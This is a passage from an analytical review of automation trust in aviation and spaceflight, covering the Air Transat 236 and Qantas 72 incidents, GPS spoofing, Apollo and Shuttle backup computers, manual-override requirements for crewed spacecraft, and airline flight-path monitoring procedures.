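Air Transat's procedures included a simple test for a leak. At each waypoint, the crew were supposed to add the fuel in the tanks to the fuel the engines had burned and compare the total with the fuel at take-off. By GPIAA's figures, when the crew decided to divert they had 8.7 tonnes left and had burned about 28.9, a total of 37.6. They had taken off with 46.9, so 9.3 tonnes were unaccounted for.

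The sum would have ruled out heavy consumption, but it would also have come out short if a gauge read too low. The crew could have told a leak from a bad gauge by watching what happened when they switched pumps. The rapid loss moved to the left wing when that wing began feeding both engines, and back to the right wing when they reversed the pumps at 05:54. A faulty gauge was unlikely to produce that pattern. But the displays showed quantities and not rates, so the pilots would have had to write down figures and times while planning a diversion.

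The crew could also have closed the crossfeed valve as a precaution, to save the fuel in the left wing in case the readings were true. This would have done little harm even if the readings were false. GPIAA calculated that if the valve had stayed closed, the aircraft would have reached Lajes with about 3.9 tonnes of fuel left. The captain considered the leak procedure but thought it would require a descent to 20,000 feet, where the aircraft would have had less performance to spare.

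Two crews had faced similar leaks in 1997. On a Virgin A340 flying from London to Tokyo, the engine readings were normal, but the crew compared the remaining fuel with what the engines had used and concluded that they had a leak. They couldn't locate it in flight, but they turned back and landed safely after losing 20 tonnes of fuel. An Air France A320 crew noticed a fuel imbalance and opened the crossfeed, as the Air Transat captain later did. They wondered whether the reading was wrong because they knew of several earlier false readings, and one engine stopped before they landed. Airbus afterwards wrote the leak checklist and added the comparison of remaining and used fuel to its cruise checks, but few airlines, if any, trained crews to recognise a leak.

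The Air Transat pilots distrusted the fuel readings partly because they trusted another computer. Pilots learned to expect the alerting display to show a warning for anything serious, and both men said the absence of one had helped persuade them that the readings were false. But the display had no warning for a fuel leak. Although their mistake looked like scepticism, it was therefore partly an omission error.

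Airbus later offered an alert that does this calculation automatically and warns the crew when more than 3.5 tonnes of fuel are missing. By GPIAA's figures, Flight 236 passed that threshold at about 05:19, some 14 minutes before the imbalance message and while the crossfeed was still closed. GPIAA recommended that France make the alert compulsory on all A330s.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard. The plane, an A330, had three air-data units, which supplied other computers with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began sending brief false values, probably because its processor was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit marked these values as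 valid, as the faulty altimeter at Amsterdam had done with its false height.

The autopilot disconnected. In the next two minutes the crew heard at least ten stall warnings, seven overspeed warnings and 22 caution chimes, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated. In a steady cruise the aircraft could not be flying both too slowly and too fast, and there was no other sign of either. The first officer's display, which used a second air-data unit, and the standby instruments, which had their own sensors, were both steady. The captain flew by these instruments, which gave him two independent checks on his own display.

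His judgement was correct, but it could not protect the aircraft because the flight-control computers were using the same false data. They compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally averaged the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked against a single false value but failed when another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers then responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

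The captain pulled back at once, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. It lost 690 feet before he regained control, and the plunge threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker plunge followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

Switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit would have prevented both plunges, but the crew received no instruction to do that. The alerting display showed a fault in the same unit's inertial part, which tracks the aircraft's motion, among other messages that kept reappearing faster than the crew could deal with them. The pilots also had no reason to connect a bad airspeed reading with the flight controls. They diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the trouble began.

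The crew's doubts also added to the captain's already heavy workload. He flew by hand for the rest of the flight, although the second autopilot took its data mainly from a healthy unit and would have worked. He had tried it for 15 seconds before the first plunge and switched it off because the procedure for unreliable airspeed required him to. The ATSB thought it understandable that the crew did not try it again, given how little they now trusted the aircraft, and flying by hand let the captain react faster to any further plunge.

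### False alarms and missed alarms

The false stall warnings continued until Flight 72 landed. If the aircraft had come close to a stall on the way down, the crew could easily have mistaken a real warning for another false one.

False alarms mainly lead people to respond to alarms later, look for confirmation first, or ignore them. Missed alarms affect what people do when no alarm sounds. A crew that knows a warning may fail to sound has a reason to check the instruments more often, as the Berlin students did after practising with an aid that missed faults. Designers often have to trade one kind of failure against the other, because a more sensitive alarm misses fewer faults but gives more false alarms.

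Even a good alarm can be wrong most of the time if the danger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft is about to hit high ground on one flight in a million. A terrain warning catches every such case but also sounds falsely on one flight in 10,000, so only about one warning in 100 is real. Pilots should still climb when they hear it, because hitting a mountain is far more than 100 times as bad as an unnecessary climb. Now suppose that the warning sounds falsely on one flight in ten. Only one warning in 100,000 is real, and a pilot who has heard dozens of them has probably never heard a true one. Sudden climbs can also injure people in the cabin or cause conflicts with other aircraft. The pilot now has good reason to hesitate, even though a real warning leaves no more time to react than before.

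### False positions and false terrain warnings

Crews who fly near war zones have faced a similar problem, because people on the ground interfere with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals so that the receiver stops giving a position, while spoofing imitates them so that it calculates a false one. EASA warned in 2024 that jamming is usually obvious to a crew, that spoofing takes longer to detect, and that crews get no specific alert to distinguish the two. NBAA (2024), the American business-aviation association, explained that the aircraft's systems accept the false data as valid.

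An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If spoofing shifts that position towards a mountain, the system can sound a "pull up!" warning when the aircraft is safe, and it can keep malfunctioning after the true signal returns. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that some pilots had climbed unnecessarily, and that preflight briefings were preparing pilots to switch off certain features or ignore false "pull up!" commands. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, written at the time of the Iran war, described such warnings on routes near the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea.

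AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) said GPS spoofing was affecting 1,500 flights a day, up from 300 in the first half of that year. Dutch pilots reported 983 cases in ten months, according to The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025). Coen George, vice-president of the Dutch pilots' association, told the newspaper that spoofing could cause false warnings or, "equally dangerous", an absence of warnings. In a poll of 2,000 flight crew described in RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024), 70% rated their concern about safety as very high or extreme. The poll measured only how worried crews were, and those most affected may have been the most likely to answer.

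By February 2026, interference with satellite navigation had led some flights to reroute or divert, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), a risk assessment by IATA, the airlines' trade association. In July, EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) called interference part of "operational reality" for many crews but said aviation was not becoming unsafe. That month EASA (2026) also revised its safety bulletin, adding, among other changes, standard wording for pilots and controllers to use when discussing interference. A controller with radar can give a crew a position that does not depend on their satellite receiver, but some air traffic displays use the position the aircraft broadcasts, which may contain the same error.

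Crews can also compare ground speed with true airspeed. EASA (2023) listed an abnormal difference between them as one sign of spoofing. The airspeed comes from air pressure and temperature, and the difference between the two speeds should match the wind. If an aircraft is flying at 450 knots through the air and its satellite receiver gives a ground speed of 150, only a 300-knot headwind would explain the difference. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), a group of some 950 people from across the industry, also advised crews to watch the date on the satellite receiver, since a sudden change suggests that the receiver may not recover properly.

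Another source is inertial navigation, which works out the aircraft's position from a known starting point by measuring every acceleration and turn, and needs no outside signal. On many aircraft, though, satellite data continually corrects the inertial position, so a false satellite position can contaminate it. The workgroup therefore told crews to switch off this "hybrid" mode where they can, and to stop the flight management computer from using satellite positions. It warned that the second step does not protect the terrain warning system or the weather radar, which may receive the satellite position separately.

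Where the airline's procedures allow it, crews may also switch off the forward-looking part of the terrain warning system to prevent false alerts in the cruise. They lose very little by doing so, because an aircraft at 35,000 feet is above every mountain on Earth and the crew can confirm its height with a pressure altimeter. During a descent through cloud near high ground, the altimeter is no longer enough, because the crew also need to know where they are. A pilot who has learned to dismiss "pull up" in the cruise may be slow to obey it during such a descent, and a crew who forget to switch the function back on may get no early warning at all.

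### Less trust and better detection

When crews trust their computers too much, lowering that trust by itself only exchanges one kind of error for another. Suppose that crews receive 100 alarming readings, of which 50 are true and 50 false. They will be wrong 50 times if they believe all of them or none of them. They will also be wrong 50 times if they believe half at random, because they will accept 25 false readings and reject 25 true ones. An independent check that is right nine times in ten would cut the errors to ten, however much the crews trusted the computer beforehand.

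Even if the Air Transat pilots had been advised to be more sceptical, they would not have known what to doubt. They needed to trust the fuel gauges more and the absence of alerts on the display less. The Qantas pilots were sceptical within two minutes, but they still could not tell which unit to switch off. Doubt was more useful to the Berlin students who had seen their aid fail, because they had learned which readings to check to confirm or refute each diagnosis.

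The same fault in the air-data units occurred on two other Qantas flights. In September 2006, a crew flying the aircraft later used for Flight 72 noticed a flickering warning light and took 30 minutes to switch off the air-data part of the faulty unit, but the aircraft did not plunge. By December 2008, Airbus had told crews to switch off both parts of a unit if its inertial part reported a fault. When the fault appeared on another A330 that month, the pilots did so in 28 seconds, without having to work out what was wrong with the unit or how it might affect the flight controls. Airbus later rewrote the software so that the same pattern of false values could no longer push the nose down.

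## Second computers, ground checks and manual control in crewed spacecraft

The Qantas pilots had three air-data units but didn't know which one to switch off. Spacecraft designers have faced the same problem since Apollo. A second computer can reveal that something is wrong, but if the two computers give conflicting answers, the crew needs a way to choose between them, sometimes within seconds.

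### Apollo's two guidance computers

The Apollo lunar module, which carried two astronauts down to the Moon, had two guidance computers. The primary computer steered it through nearly all of the descent. A smaller one, the abort guidance system, tracked the flight separately. It couldn't land the spacecraft, but if the primary failed, it could steer the crew back to orbit, where a third astronaut stayed in the command module.

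NASA had a different contractor develop the lander's backup computer so that the two computers would be less likely to share a mistake, according to Ragsdale's memo *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*. The computers also used different motion sensors. The primary's were on a platform that kept its orientation relative to the stars, while the backup's were fixed to the body of the spacecraft. But the backup took its starting position and speed from the primary just before the descent, so an error in either value would affect both computers.

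In *A Preliminary Analysis of Failure Detection and Guidance System Monitoring*, Hackler and Chilton (1966) studied how the crew of a lunar lander could tell which of its two computers had failed. They were less worried about sudden failures, because the lander responded slowly enough for the crew to react. A sensor that drifted gradually was harder to notice. The crew could compare the two computers at set times and use a chart to check whether the difference between them was normal. If it was too large, one of the computers had failed, but the crew could not tell which one from this comparison.

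Hackler and Chilton explained that the computer showing the spacecraft off course may be the one working properly. If a faulty sensor makes the primary computer overestimate the height by 1,000 feet, the primary steers until its own figure matches the plan, which puts the spacecraft 1,000 feet too low. Its display then shows a perfect descent. The backup correctly shows the spacecraft 1,000 feet too low, so it appears to have failed.

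The crew therefore needed a third source:

| Third source | What it measured | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Landing radar | Height above the ground, later also rate of descent | Gave no useful height for about the first 200 seconds, and uneven ground blurred the comparison |
| Rendezvous radar | Speed relative to the command module | Crew had to look up the expected value on a chart |
| Tracking from Earth | Speed along the line between Earth and the lander | Arrived about three seconds late and also needed a chart |

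The primary computer was steering, so if the speed measured from Earth matched the chart, the primary was probably working and the backup had probably failed. If the speed didn't match, the crew had to assume the primary had failed.

The landing radar stopped being an independent check once the primary computer began using its readings. From about 25,000 feet, the computer blended the radar's height into its own estimate, giving the radar a weight of 0.1 at first and 0.55 later. At the higher weight, one update would cut a 1,000-foot difference between the two to 450 feet, and a second would cut it to about 200, even if the radar was wrong. Hackler and Chilton concluded that nobody should use the radar after the first update to decide which computer had failed.

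They also calculated whether a crew would notice a drifting sensor in time. Seven minutes into the descent, the most dangerous kind of accelerometer fault had to reach about nine times the normal error before the lander could no longer abort safely. Comparing the two computers would almost certainly reveal a fault of about five times the normal error. The margin is comfortable, but the calculation assumes that the astronauts read every number and chart correctly. In the eye-tracking experiment, many of the airline pilots looked at a wrong mode and did not act on it.

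During the actual landings, mission control did much of this checking. Controllers continually compared the speeds from the two computers with the speed from tracking and looked for any that disagreed with the other two, using limits they had set before the flight.

A second computer also gives the crew more switches to set wrongly. Apollo 10 first used the abort system in May 1969, to rehearse an abort in lunar orbit. Jackson (2019) recounts in *Lunar Landing Backup* that the lander began to spin because a mode switch was in the wrong position. The crew had to steady it by hand.

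### The program alarms on Apollo 11

About five minutes into the Apollo 11 descent on 20 July 1969, the primary computer displayed a 1202 alarm. Michael Collins, listening from the command module, didn't know what it meant and reached for his checklist. Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11* includes Collins's recollection that Houston told the crew to carry on before he could find the number.

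Adler (1998), who helped write the lander's software, explains the alarm in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*. The computer switched between many small jobs. Each job needed one of seven blocks of memory, and some also needed one of five larger blocks. Alarm 1202 meant the computer had run out of the smaller blocks, and 1201, which appeared later in the descent, meant it had run out of the larger ones.

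The rendezvous radar caused the alarms, although the landing didn't need it. Adler blamed wrongly set switches, but the switches did harm only because engineers had badly specified the connection between the radar and the computer. Counting a continuous stream of pulses from the radar left the computer too little time for its other work, and unfinished jobs piled up. At each alarm the computer restarted, dropped the surplus radar jobs, and resumed steering the engine and running the crew's display.

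The controllers had mishandled this kind of alarm before. On 5 July, simulation supervisor Richard Koos set off a 1201 alarm during a practice landing, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, couldn't identify it and called off the landing. Koos told the team they had been wrong and gave them four more hours of practice on program alarms the next day.

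Defense Media Network gives the simulated alarm as 1202, but agrees that Bales's abort was a mistake. It adds that the controllers then listed every alarm code with the right response, and that Bales's colleague Jack Garman kept the list under the glass of his console. *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call* reproduces the list.

According to the list, the landing could continue provided the computer was still guiding the spacecraft properly. The controllers needed current data to judge this, and their displays showed that navigation and guidance were working. The computer really was overloaded, as the alarm indicated, so neither trusting nor distrusting the alarm would have settled whether to land. The rehearsal had also closely resembled the real event. Practice should help most in such cases, judging by the Berlin experiments, in which practising one kind of failure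 improved only the matching kind of check.

### What Armstrong saw through the window

A different error on Apollo 11 set off no alarm. As the descent began, the primary computer and the tracking from Earth differed by 18 feet per second on the lander's vertical speed, within the limit of 35. A failing sensor would normally have made the difference grow, but it stayed constant, so the likely cause was a mistake in the starting position.

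Ragsdale traces most of that mistake to the minutes after the lander undocked. Neil Armstrong fired the thrusters to test them while the program that measured acceleration was switched off, so the computer did not record the small pushes. Other explanations include irregularities in the Moon's gravity and air left in the docking tunnel, but Ragsdale doubts that these were large enough.

The lander was heading about four miles past its target, towards a crater surrounded by boulders the size of cars. The backup computer couldn't reveal the navigation error because it had started from the same wrong position, and neither computer had information about the boulders. Armstrong saw them through the window and flew beyond the crater. Ragsdale thinks a fully automatic landing would probably have crashed.

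Armstrong steered the lander by tilting it and chose its rate of descent, while the computer worked the throttle to hold that rate. All six Apollo landings used this arrangement. NASA had given up on a mode in which the pilot also worked the throttle, because simulations showed it was too much for one person.

The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system, but no crew used it all the way to touchdown in the programme's 135 flights. On the third flight, in 1982, it flew the Shuttle down to about 125 feet before the commander took over, and the nose then pitched up and down severely as he tried to correct it. A pilot who takes over that late has almost no time to learn how the vehicle responds. On the first flight, John Young took over much earlier, during re-entry at about 20 times the speed of sound, to stop an oscillation. He had time to steady the Shuttle and return control to the computers.

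### The Shuttle's four matching computers and the fifth

During launch and re-entry, four of the Shuttle's computers ran the same software on the same data. If a fault in one made its commands differ, the other three outvoted it. MIT Technology Review's *Are we making spacecraft too autonomous?* (2020) describes a fifth computer with entirely different software, which could fly the Shuttle if a fault affected the other four. The crew engaged it by pressing a button on the control stick.

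Voting works well against faults that affect one machine at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four computers has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight. The chance that two or more break down is about six in a million.

Freed, Bonasso and colleagues point out in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that software, unlike hardware, doesn't wear out. It fails because of design errors that testing missed. Four computers running the same program on the same data will make the same mistake at the same time, so a vote among them won't detect it. If such an error comes up on one flight in 10,000, it adds 100 failures per million flights, and a fifth identical computer wouldn't prevent any of them. A backup running a different program that worked 99 times in 100 when the crew needed it would reduce the 100 failures to one.

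The Shuttle's first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, was an early example of a different program exposing a fault. The four main computers had started up with a small timing error, which went unnoticed among them because they agreed with one another. The fifth computer, which ran the different program, couldn't synchronise with them, and NASA called off the launch. Years of testing had missed the error, which had about a one-in-67 chance of occurring each time the computers started up. The Shuttle flew two days later.

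Separately written software isn't fully independent. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 students each wrote a program to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Errors in the specification or the sensors can also make both the main and backup programs wrong.

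The Shuttle's backup also depended on the crew to engage it. They would have had to recognise, perhaps during launch, that four computers that agreed with each other were all wrong. No crew ever engaged the backup in flight, so nobody knows how reliably crews would have done so when needed.

### One fault and many alarms

The Shuttle's cockpit had hundreds of switches and buttons, and one fault could set off alarms in several systems at once. If an electrical circuit failed, for example, the pumps, sensors and controllers it powered might each produce a message. The crew had to trace the messages back to the cause using gauges and printed procedures, while flight controllers in Houston did the same with more data.

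Five seconds after Columbia lifted off in July 1999, a short circuit cut the power to one of the two controllers on each of two main engines. The other controllers kept the engines running. The crew reported a warning about the chemistry of a fuel cell, one of the units that made the Shuttle's electricity. Flight controllers on the ground recognised the brief short circuit from their own data and told the crew what to switch off. Without that help, a crew relying on the most prominent message could easily have started by troubleshooting the fuel cell.

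In the early 2000s NASA designed new Shuttle displays arranged around the crew's tasks, and planned to add software that would identify the original fault behind a set of alarms. In simulator trials, astronauts understood the vehicle's state better with the new displays and reported a lower workload. NASA cancelled the upgrade after deciding to retire the Shuttle. Better displays make it easier to check a diagnosis, but software that identifies the fault can also lead people to accept a wrong answer, as many of the Berlin students did.

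Rudisill, in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a NASA report that applies lessons from airliners to spacecraft, warns about automation that is "strong and silent". In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, which hid how close the aircraft was to its limits. The aircraft went into an uncontrolled dive before the pilot recovered it. A spacecraft computer that quietly compensates for a weak thruster could likewise hide how close the spacecraft is to its limits, so crews need to see how much the automation is correcting as well as which mode it is in.

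### Taking over from Starliner, Dragon and Orion

NASA requires crewed spacecraft to offer manual control. It also requires that crews be able to override the automation, unless doing so would itself cause a catastrophe. The meaning of "manual" varies a good deal between vehicles.

In June 2024, five of the manoeuvring thrusters on Boeing's Starliner dropped out as it approached the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. The commander, Butch Wilmore, held the capsule steady by hand. Controllers then restarted four of the five by remote command, and Starliner docked automatically. ArcaMax rightly cites the flight as a case in which manual control helped a crew, but Wilmore could hold the position only with the thrusters that still worked, and restoring the others took commands from the ground. NASA later decided to bring the capsule home empty.

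According to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, auditors at NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, attributed the Starliner flight's poor performance partly to NASA's overconfidence in the design and partly to an unrealistic schedule. NASA also hadn't used its right to see certain data, which would have shown it failures during simulator training.

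Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, had already raised the question of what astronauts could have fixed. A wrongly set timer made the capsule burn its thrusters too early, and it never reached the station. NASA's administrator at the time, Jim Bridenstine, said it very well might have done so with an astronaut aboard. MIT Technology Review's claim that a crew could easily have overridden a second software error, which might have destroyed the spacecraft, seems too confident. Engineers found that error by testing on the ground while the capsule was in orbit, and a crew who hadn't been warned would have had to recognise it after it had begun to do damage.

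SpaceX's Crew Dragon flies to the International Space Station and docks automatically. Its crew can start an abort and override the software in some situations, but mainly through touch screens that depend on the same software. MIT Technology Review reports that the crew can't bypass the software entirely, even in an emergency. This kind of manual control lets a crew correct a wrong command from the software, but it doesn't protect them if the software fails.

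NASA's Orion, which is designed to carry crews to the Moon, has backup software like the Shuttle's. It also has automatic functions that bypass the software for a few critical actions, such as releasing the parachutes. For Artemis II, Orion's first flight with a crew, NASA planned a test in which the astronauts would steer by hand near their discarded rocket stage. Such a test lets a crew learn how the spacecraft handles before they need to take over.

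NASA granted SpaceX a waiver from the full manual-control requirement for Crew Dragon. SpaceX had already flown the cargo version of the capsule for years, and by the time of NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Its Commercial Crew Program*, Crew Dragon had flown 12 crewed missions to the station since its certification in 2020. This record is good evidence that the automation works in ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence about rare faults, because a few dozen flights may not include any.

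### The dispute over the lunar landers

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build the landers for its Artemis missions, with the first landing planned for 2028. NASA's Office of Inspector General, quoted by the space journalist Leonard David, says the manual control requirement "allows the crew to override automated systems during descent". NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether SpaceX's lander, a version of Starship, will meet this requirement.

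In March 2026, NASA OIG reported that the risk was getting worse. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains that the auditors worried about the lander's critical design review, after which major changes become expensive. They wrote that without a solution by then, NASA "may lock in automation as the only available landing method". They thought SpaceX might ask for another waiver to stay on schedule, and pointed out that Starship won't have the years of earlier flights that Dragon had. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions on manual control. In May, OIG still described the disagreement with SpaceX as unresolved.

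Armstrong's landing is weaker evidence for manual control in modern spacecraft than it was for Apollo. He avoided a hazard that neither computer could detect, because Apollo's computers had no images of the ground. A modern lander can compare camera images with a map and scan for boulders, which would have detected both the navigation error and the crater. Ragsdale notes that many of Apollo's problems came from primitive computers and no longer apply.

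Starship is 171 feet tall, compared with 23 feet for the Apollo lander, and the auditors feared that it could tip over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole. A pilot would find it hard to judge a slope of a few degrees by eye, so the crew would probably depend on instruments as well as the window. If those instruments used the same sensors as the landing computer, a pilot who took over could still steer towards the same bad ground.

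A manual override is useful when the automation fails in a way nobody foresaw and the crew can see that it has, even if pilots are no better than computers at ordinary landings. The crew therefore need a separate source of information and enough time to act on it. The Shuttle's third landing showed the risk of relying on a takeover in the last few seconds.

The auditors recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons it could apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed. An uncrewed Starship has to land on the Moon before any crew does, which will test the automatic landing once. One success would be reassuring but wouldn't be enough to show that failures are rare.

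### When mission control is too far away to help

Radio signals take a little over a second to reach the Moon, so controllers could answer the Apollo 11 crew almost at once. Between Earth and Mars, a question and its answer can take up to 40 minutes. With the longest delay, the same alarm five minutes into a 12-minute descent would reach Earth 13 minutes after the landing, and the reply would arrive 20 minutes after that.

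Mission control could still help a crew near Mars with slower problems. A crew with ten hours to find a leak could exchange about 15 questions and answers with Earth, but a crew with half an hour could exchange none. Before the Apollo 14 landing, a faulty switch could have sent the computer a false command to abort. A programmer on the ground found a way to make the computer ignore the switch, and the crew typed in the change. The astronauts had time to wait for this fix because they were still in orbit. A crew near Mars could get the same kind of help if their spacecraft could safely stay as it was for an hour or two.

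For faster problems, the crew themselves would need the knowledge that Apollo's controllers supplied. Collins's experience shows that a good library is not enough, because he had the right checklist in his hands and controllers on the ground were still quicker. The crew would also need their own way to tell whether the computer was working, to replace the tracking and extra displays that controllers had.

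Past flights may make crews look more self-sufficient than they are. *Risk of Inadequate Human-Computer Interaction*, a NASA evidence review by Holden, Ezer and Vos, calls ground control a "safety net" that may have hidden problems with onboard displays. Controllers usually noticed when astronauts made a mistake, and answered their questions when they couldn't find something. The review also describes a culture in which confident astronauts put up with awkward equipment because they could make it work. NASA has rarely studied these problems during real missions, so much of the review's evidence comes from crew comments and aviation.

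Onboard software could take over some of the diagnosis, but mission managers have been reluctant to let it. Freed and colleagues cite Remote Agent, a program that NASA had meant to control its Deep Space 1 probe for the whole mission. Managers allowed it only partial control for two noncritical weeks. Their caution was reasonable, because part of the program then locked up in flight from a kind of error that analysts had already found and removed elsewhere in the software.

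Freed and his colleagues think a long history of use may be the best reason to trust complex software. Spacecraft fly too rarely to build up such a history quickly, and a long history can also make a crew complacent.

### What people trust, and what crews say they want

NASA has begun to study trust in the tools that crews would use far from Earth. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski asked 31 people to plan an astronaut's day with Playbook, a scheduling program that marks any activity that breaks a rule. Most had little planning experience. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the program at an average of 5.94 out of 7.

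People who found Playbook more attractive tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.69), as did those who found it more efficient (0.64). Trust was not significantly related to workload, planning experience or general willingness to trust others, though the researchers caution that workload and experience may have varied too little to reveal a link. They suggest that making a program easier to use could help people trust it to the right degree.

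The experiment can't support that last step. Playbook worked perfectly throughout, so high trust was always appropriate, and the experiment couldn't show whether a pleasant program makes people slower to notice its mistakes. That matters because a program can be easy to use and still be wrong. The participants also filled in both questionnaires at the end, and someone who liked the program may have given it high marks on everything. The study measured trust but not reliance, and the two can differ, as they did for the Berlin students.

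For the doctoral dissertation *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed astronauts and analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Invitations went to all 123 people in NASA's offices for the two groups. Twenty-seven began the survey and 25 finished it. About 63% were analog astronauts, and eight people (about 30%) had flown in space.

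None of the respondents wanted artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions entirely by itself. Most preferred it to act as a supervised assistant, and nearly all wanted a human to be able to override it at any time. In the scenario where the most respondents asked for high reliability, 92% wanted the system to be error-free at least 99% of the time. Most said they "somewhat" trusted AI in high-stakes settings.

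Anderson gives a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Even in a random sample of this size, finding no support for full autonomy would be compatible with about one person in ten favouring it. The survey is reasonable evidence that most crew members want an override, because the preference was so lopsided, but it provides little evidence about how astronauts differ from analog astronauts.

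The 99% standard is also less strict than it sounds. If a spacecraft had one fault a week on a three-year trip to Mars and back, an aid that was right 99% of the time would give one or two wrong diagnoses on average. The crew might work with it for more than a year before its first error. They could override a wrong diagnosis, but only if they were still checking the aid's work. The pilots in NASA's false-fire experiment also had full control of their engines, and nearly all of them shut down a healthy one.

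## Monitoring procedures, hand-flying and failure training in airlines

Airlines have tried to keep pilots checking the automation by prescribing what they say and do when it changes something, having them fly by hand, and simulating equipment failures in training.

Much of the US effort followed the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. The plane lost 50 knots of airspeed in 22 seconds without either pilot noticing, and stalled. All 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), the NTSB found that Colgan had discussed monitoring in its training but had not taught pilots how to do it better. In November 2013 the FAA issued a rule requiring airlines to include monitoring in scenario-based training and crews to follow their airline's monitoring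 procedures. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

The rule left the details to others. A group of airlines, pilots' unions, manufacturers and government agencies wrote the guide, drawing on their own expertise and what some airlines already did. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a later set of non-binding recommendations, draws on studies of accidents and incidents. Most of the detailed advice in both is therefore expert opinion about what should work rather than the result of trials.

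### One altitude change

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 10,000 feet on autopilot when a controller clears it to climb to 13,000. If the crew follow the guide's suggestions, the climb goes like this:

| Moment | What the pilots do | Mistake this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Pilot monitoring reads it back to the controller; pilot flying acknowledges it | A misheard altitude |
| Setting | Pilot flying sets 13,000; both point to the number and confirm it | A wrong number |
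| Mode | Pilot flying selects a climb mode, points to the mode annunciator and reads the new mode aloud | A wrong mode, or one that did not engage |
| Climb | At least one pilot keeps watching the flight path | An aircraft that is not doing what the mode should make it do |
| 12,000 feet | Pilot flying says there are 1,000 feet to go and names the mode that should come next; pilot monitoring calls out the height | A crew who have stopped watching |
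| 13,000 feet | Pilot flying reads out "ALT HOLD" | A failure to level off |

Some of these checks are less independent than others. If both pilots mishear the clearance as 12,000 feet, they will both confirm the same wrong number, and only the controller can catch the mistake. Pilots who read the mode aloud still have to look at the altimeter.

The call at 12,000 feet matters because an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute covers the last 1,000 feet in only 30 seconds. If the autopilot then fails to level off, the aircraft is 300 feet too high nine seconds later.

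The procedure prompts pilots to look whenever they change something themselves, but it is weaker when the autopilot changes mode on its own. In a 2013 incident that the guide quotes, an Airbus A321 dropped out of its programmed descent into a simpler mode while the two pilots were talking. The aircraft crossed a point at 14,000 feet where it should have been between 15,000 and 16,000.

### Callouts and confirmations

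The NASA researchers Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed crews on 60 flights at three airlines and counted between one and 19 departures from monitoring procedures per flight. Missing or late callouts were the most common, and 137 of the 211 involved the call at 1,000 feet to go, which pilots either omitted or made only after the automatic chime had sounded. Pilots who wait for the chime rely on the automation both to remind them and to level off the aircraft.

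The guide recommends adding more detail to the calls. The FAA is more cautious, because some airlines have found that crews call out every mode change reliably until they get busy, then stop. Some airlines now ask for a callout only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical time, such as during a go-around. This reduces talking, but pilots can announce an unexpected change only after noticing it, and pilots in the eye-tracking experiment were slowest to look at unexpected changes. The FAA leaves the choice to each airline, and its evidence on this point comes from airlines' experience.

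Crews also confirm what they type into the flight management computer. In one procedure, called "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene", one pilot enters a change of route and the other checks it before it takes effect. Both then watch whether the aircraft follows the new route, and step in if it doesn't. The FAA cites a sample of reports, published by IATA, in which pilots failed to notice 44% of the errors in entering data or using the computer.

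A pilot who is supposed to confirm an entry can easily end up just watching it being made. An A320 captain described how his first officer changed the take-off data for another runway and entered the wrong flap setting. The captain wrote that he had "simply watched the data being loaded, thinking that I was verifying it". To verify it, he would have had to compare the entry with the figures for the new runway.

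The FAA also recommends "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare a computer's answer with a rough figure of their own. For example, an airliner needs about three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet, so a descent from 35,000 feet should start a little over 100 miles out. If the computer's starting point is 60 miles out, something is wrong. The check takes a few seconds, but it can't catch small errors, and it needs a reliable rule of thumb, which the Emirates pilots did not have for take-off speeds.

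### Moving other work out of busy moments

The guide divides a flight into periods of high, medium and low vulnerability. Vulnerability is high when the aircraft is turning, changing speed, close to the ground or within 1,000 feet of levelling off. Both pilots should watch the flight path at these times and put off everything else. During the rest of a climb or descent, the pilot monitoring may do essential work, such as preparing for a different runway. In level cruise the pilots can eat or do paperwork, as long as one of them keeps watching.

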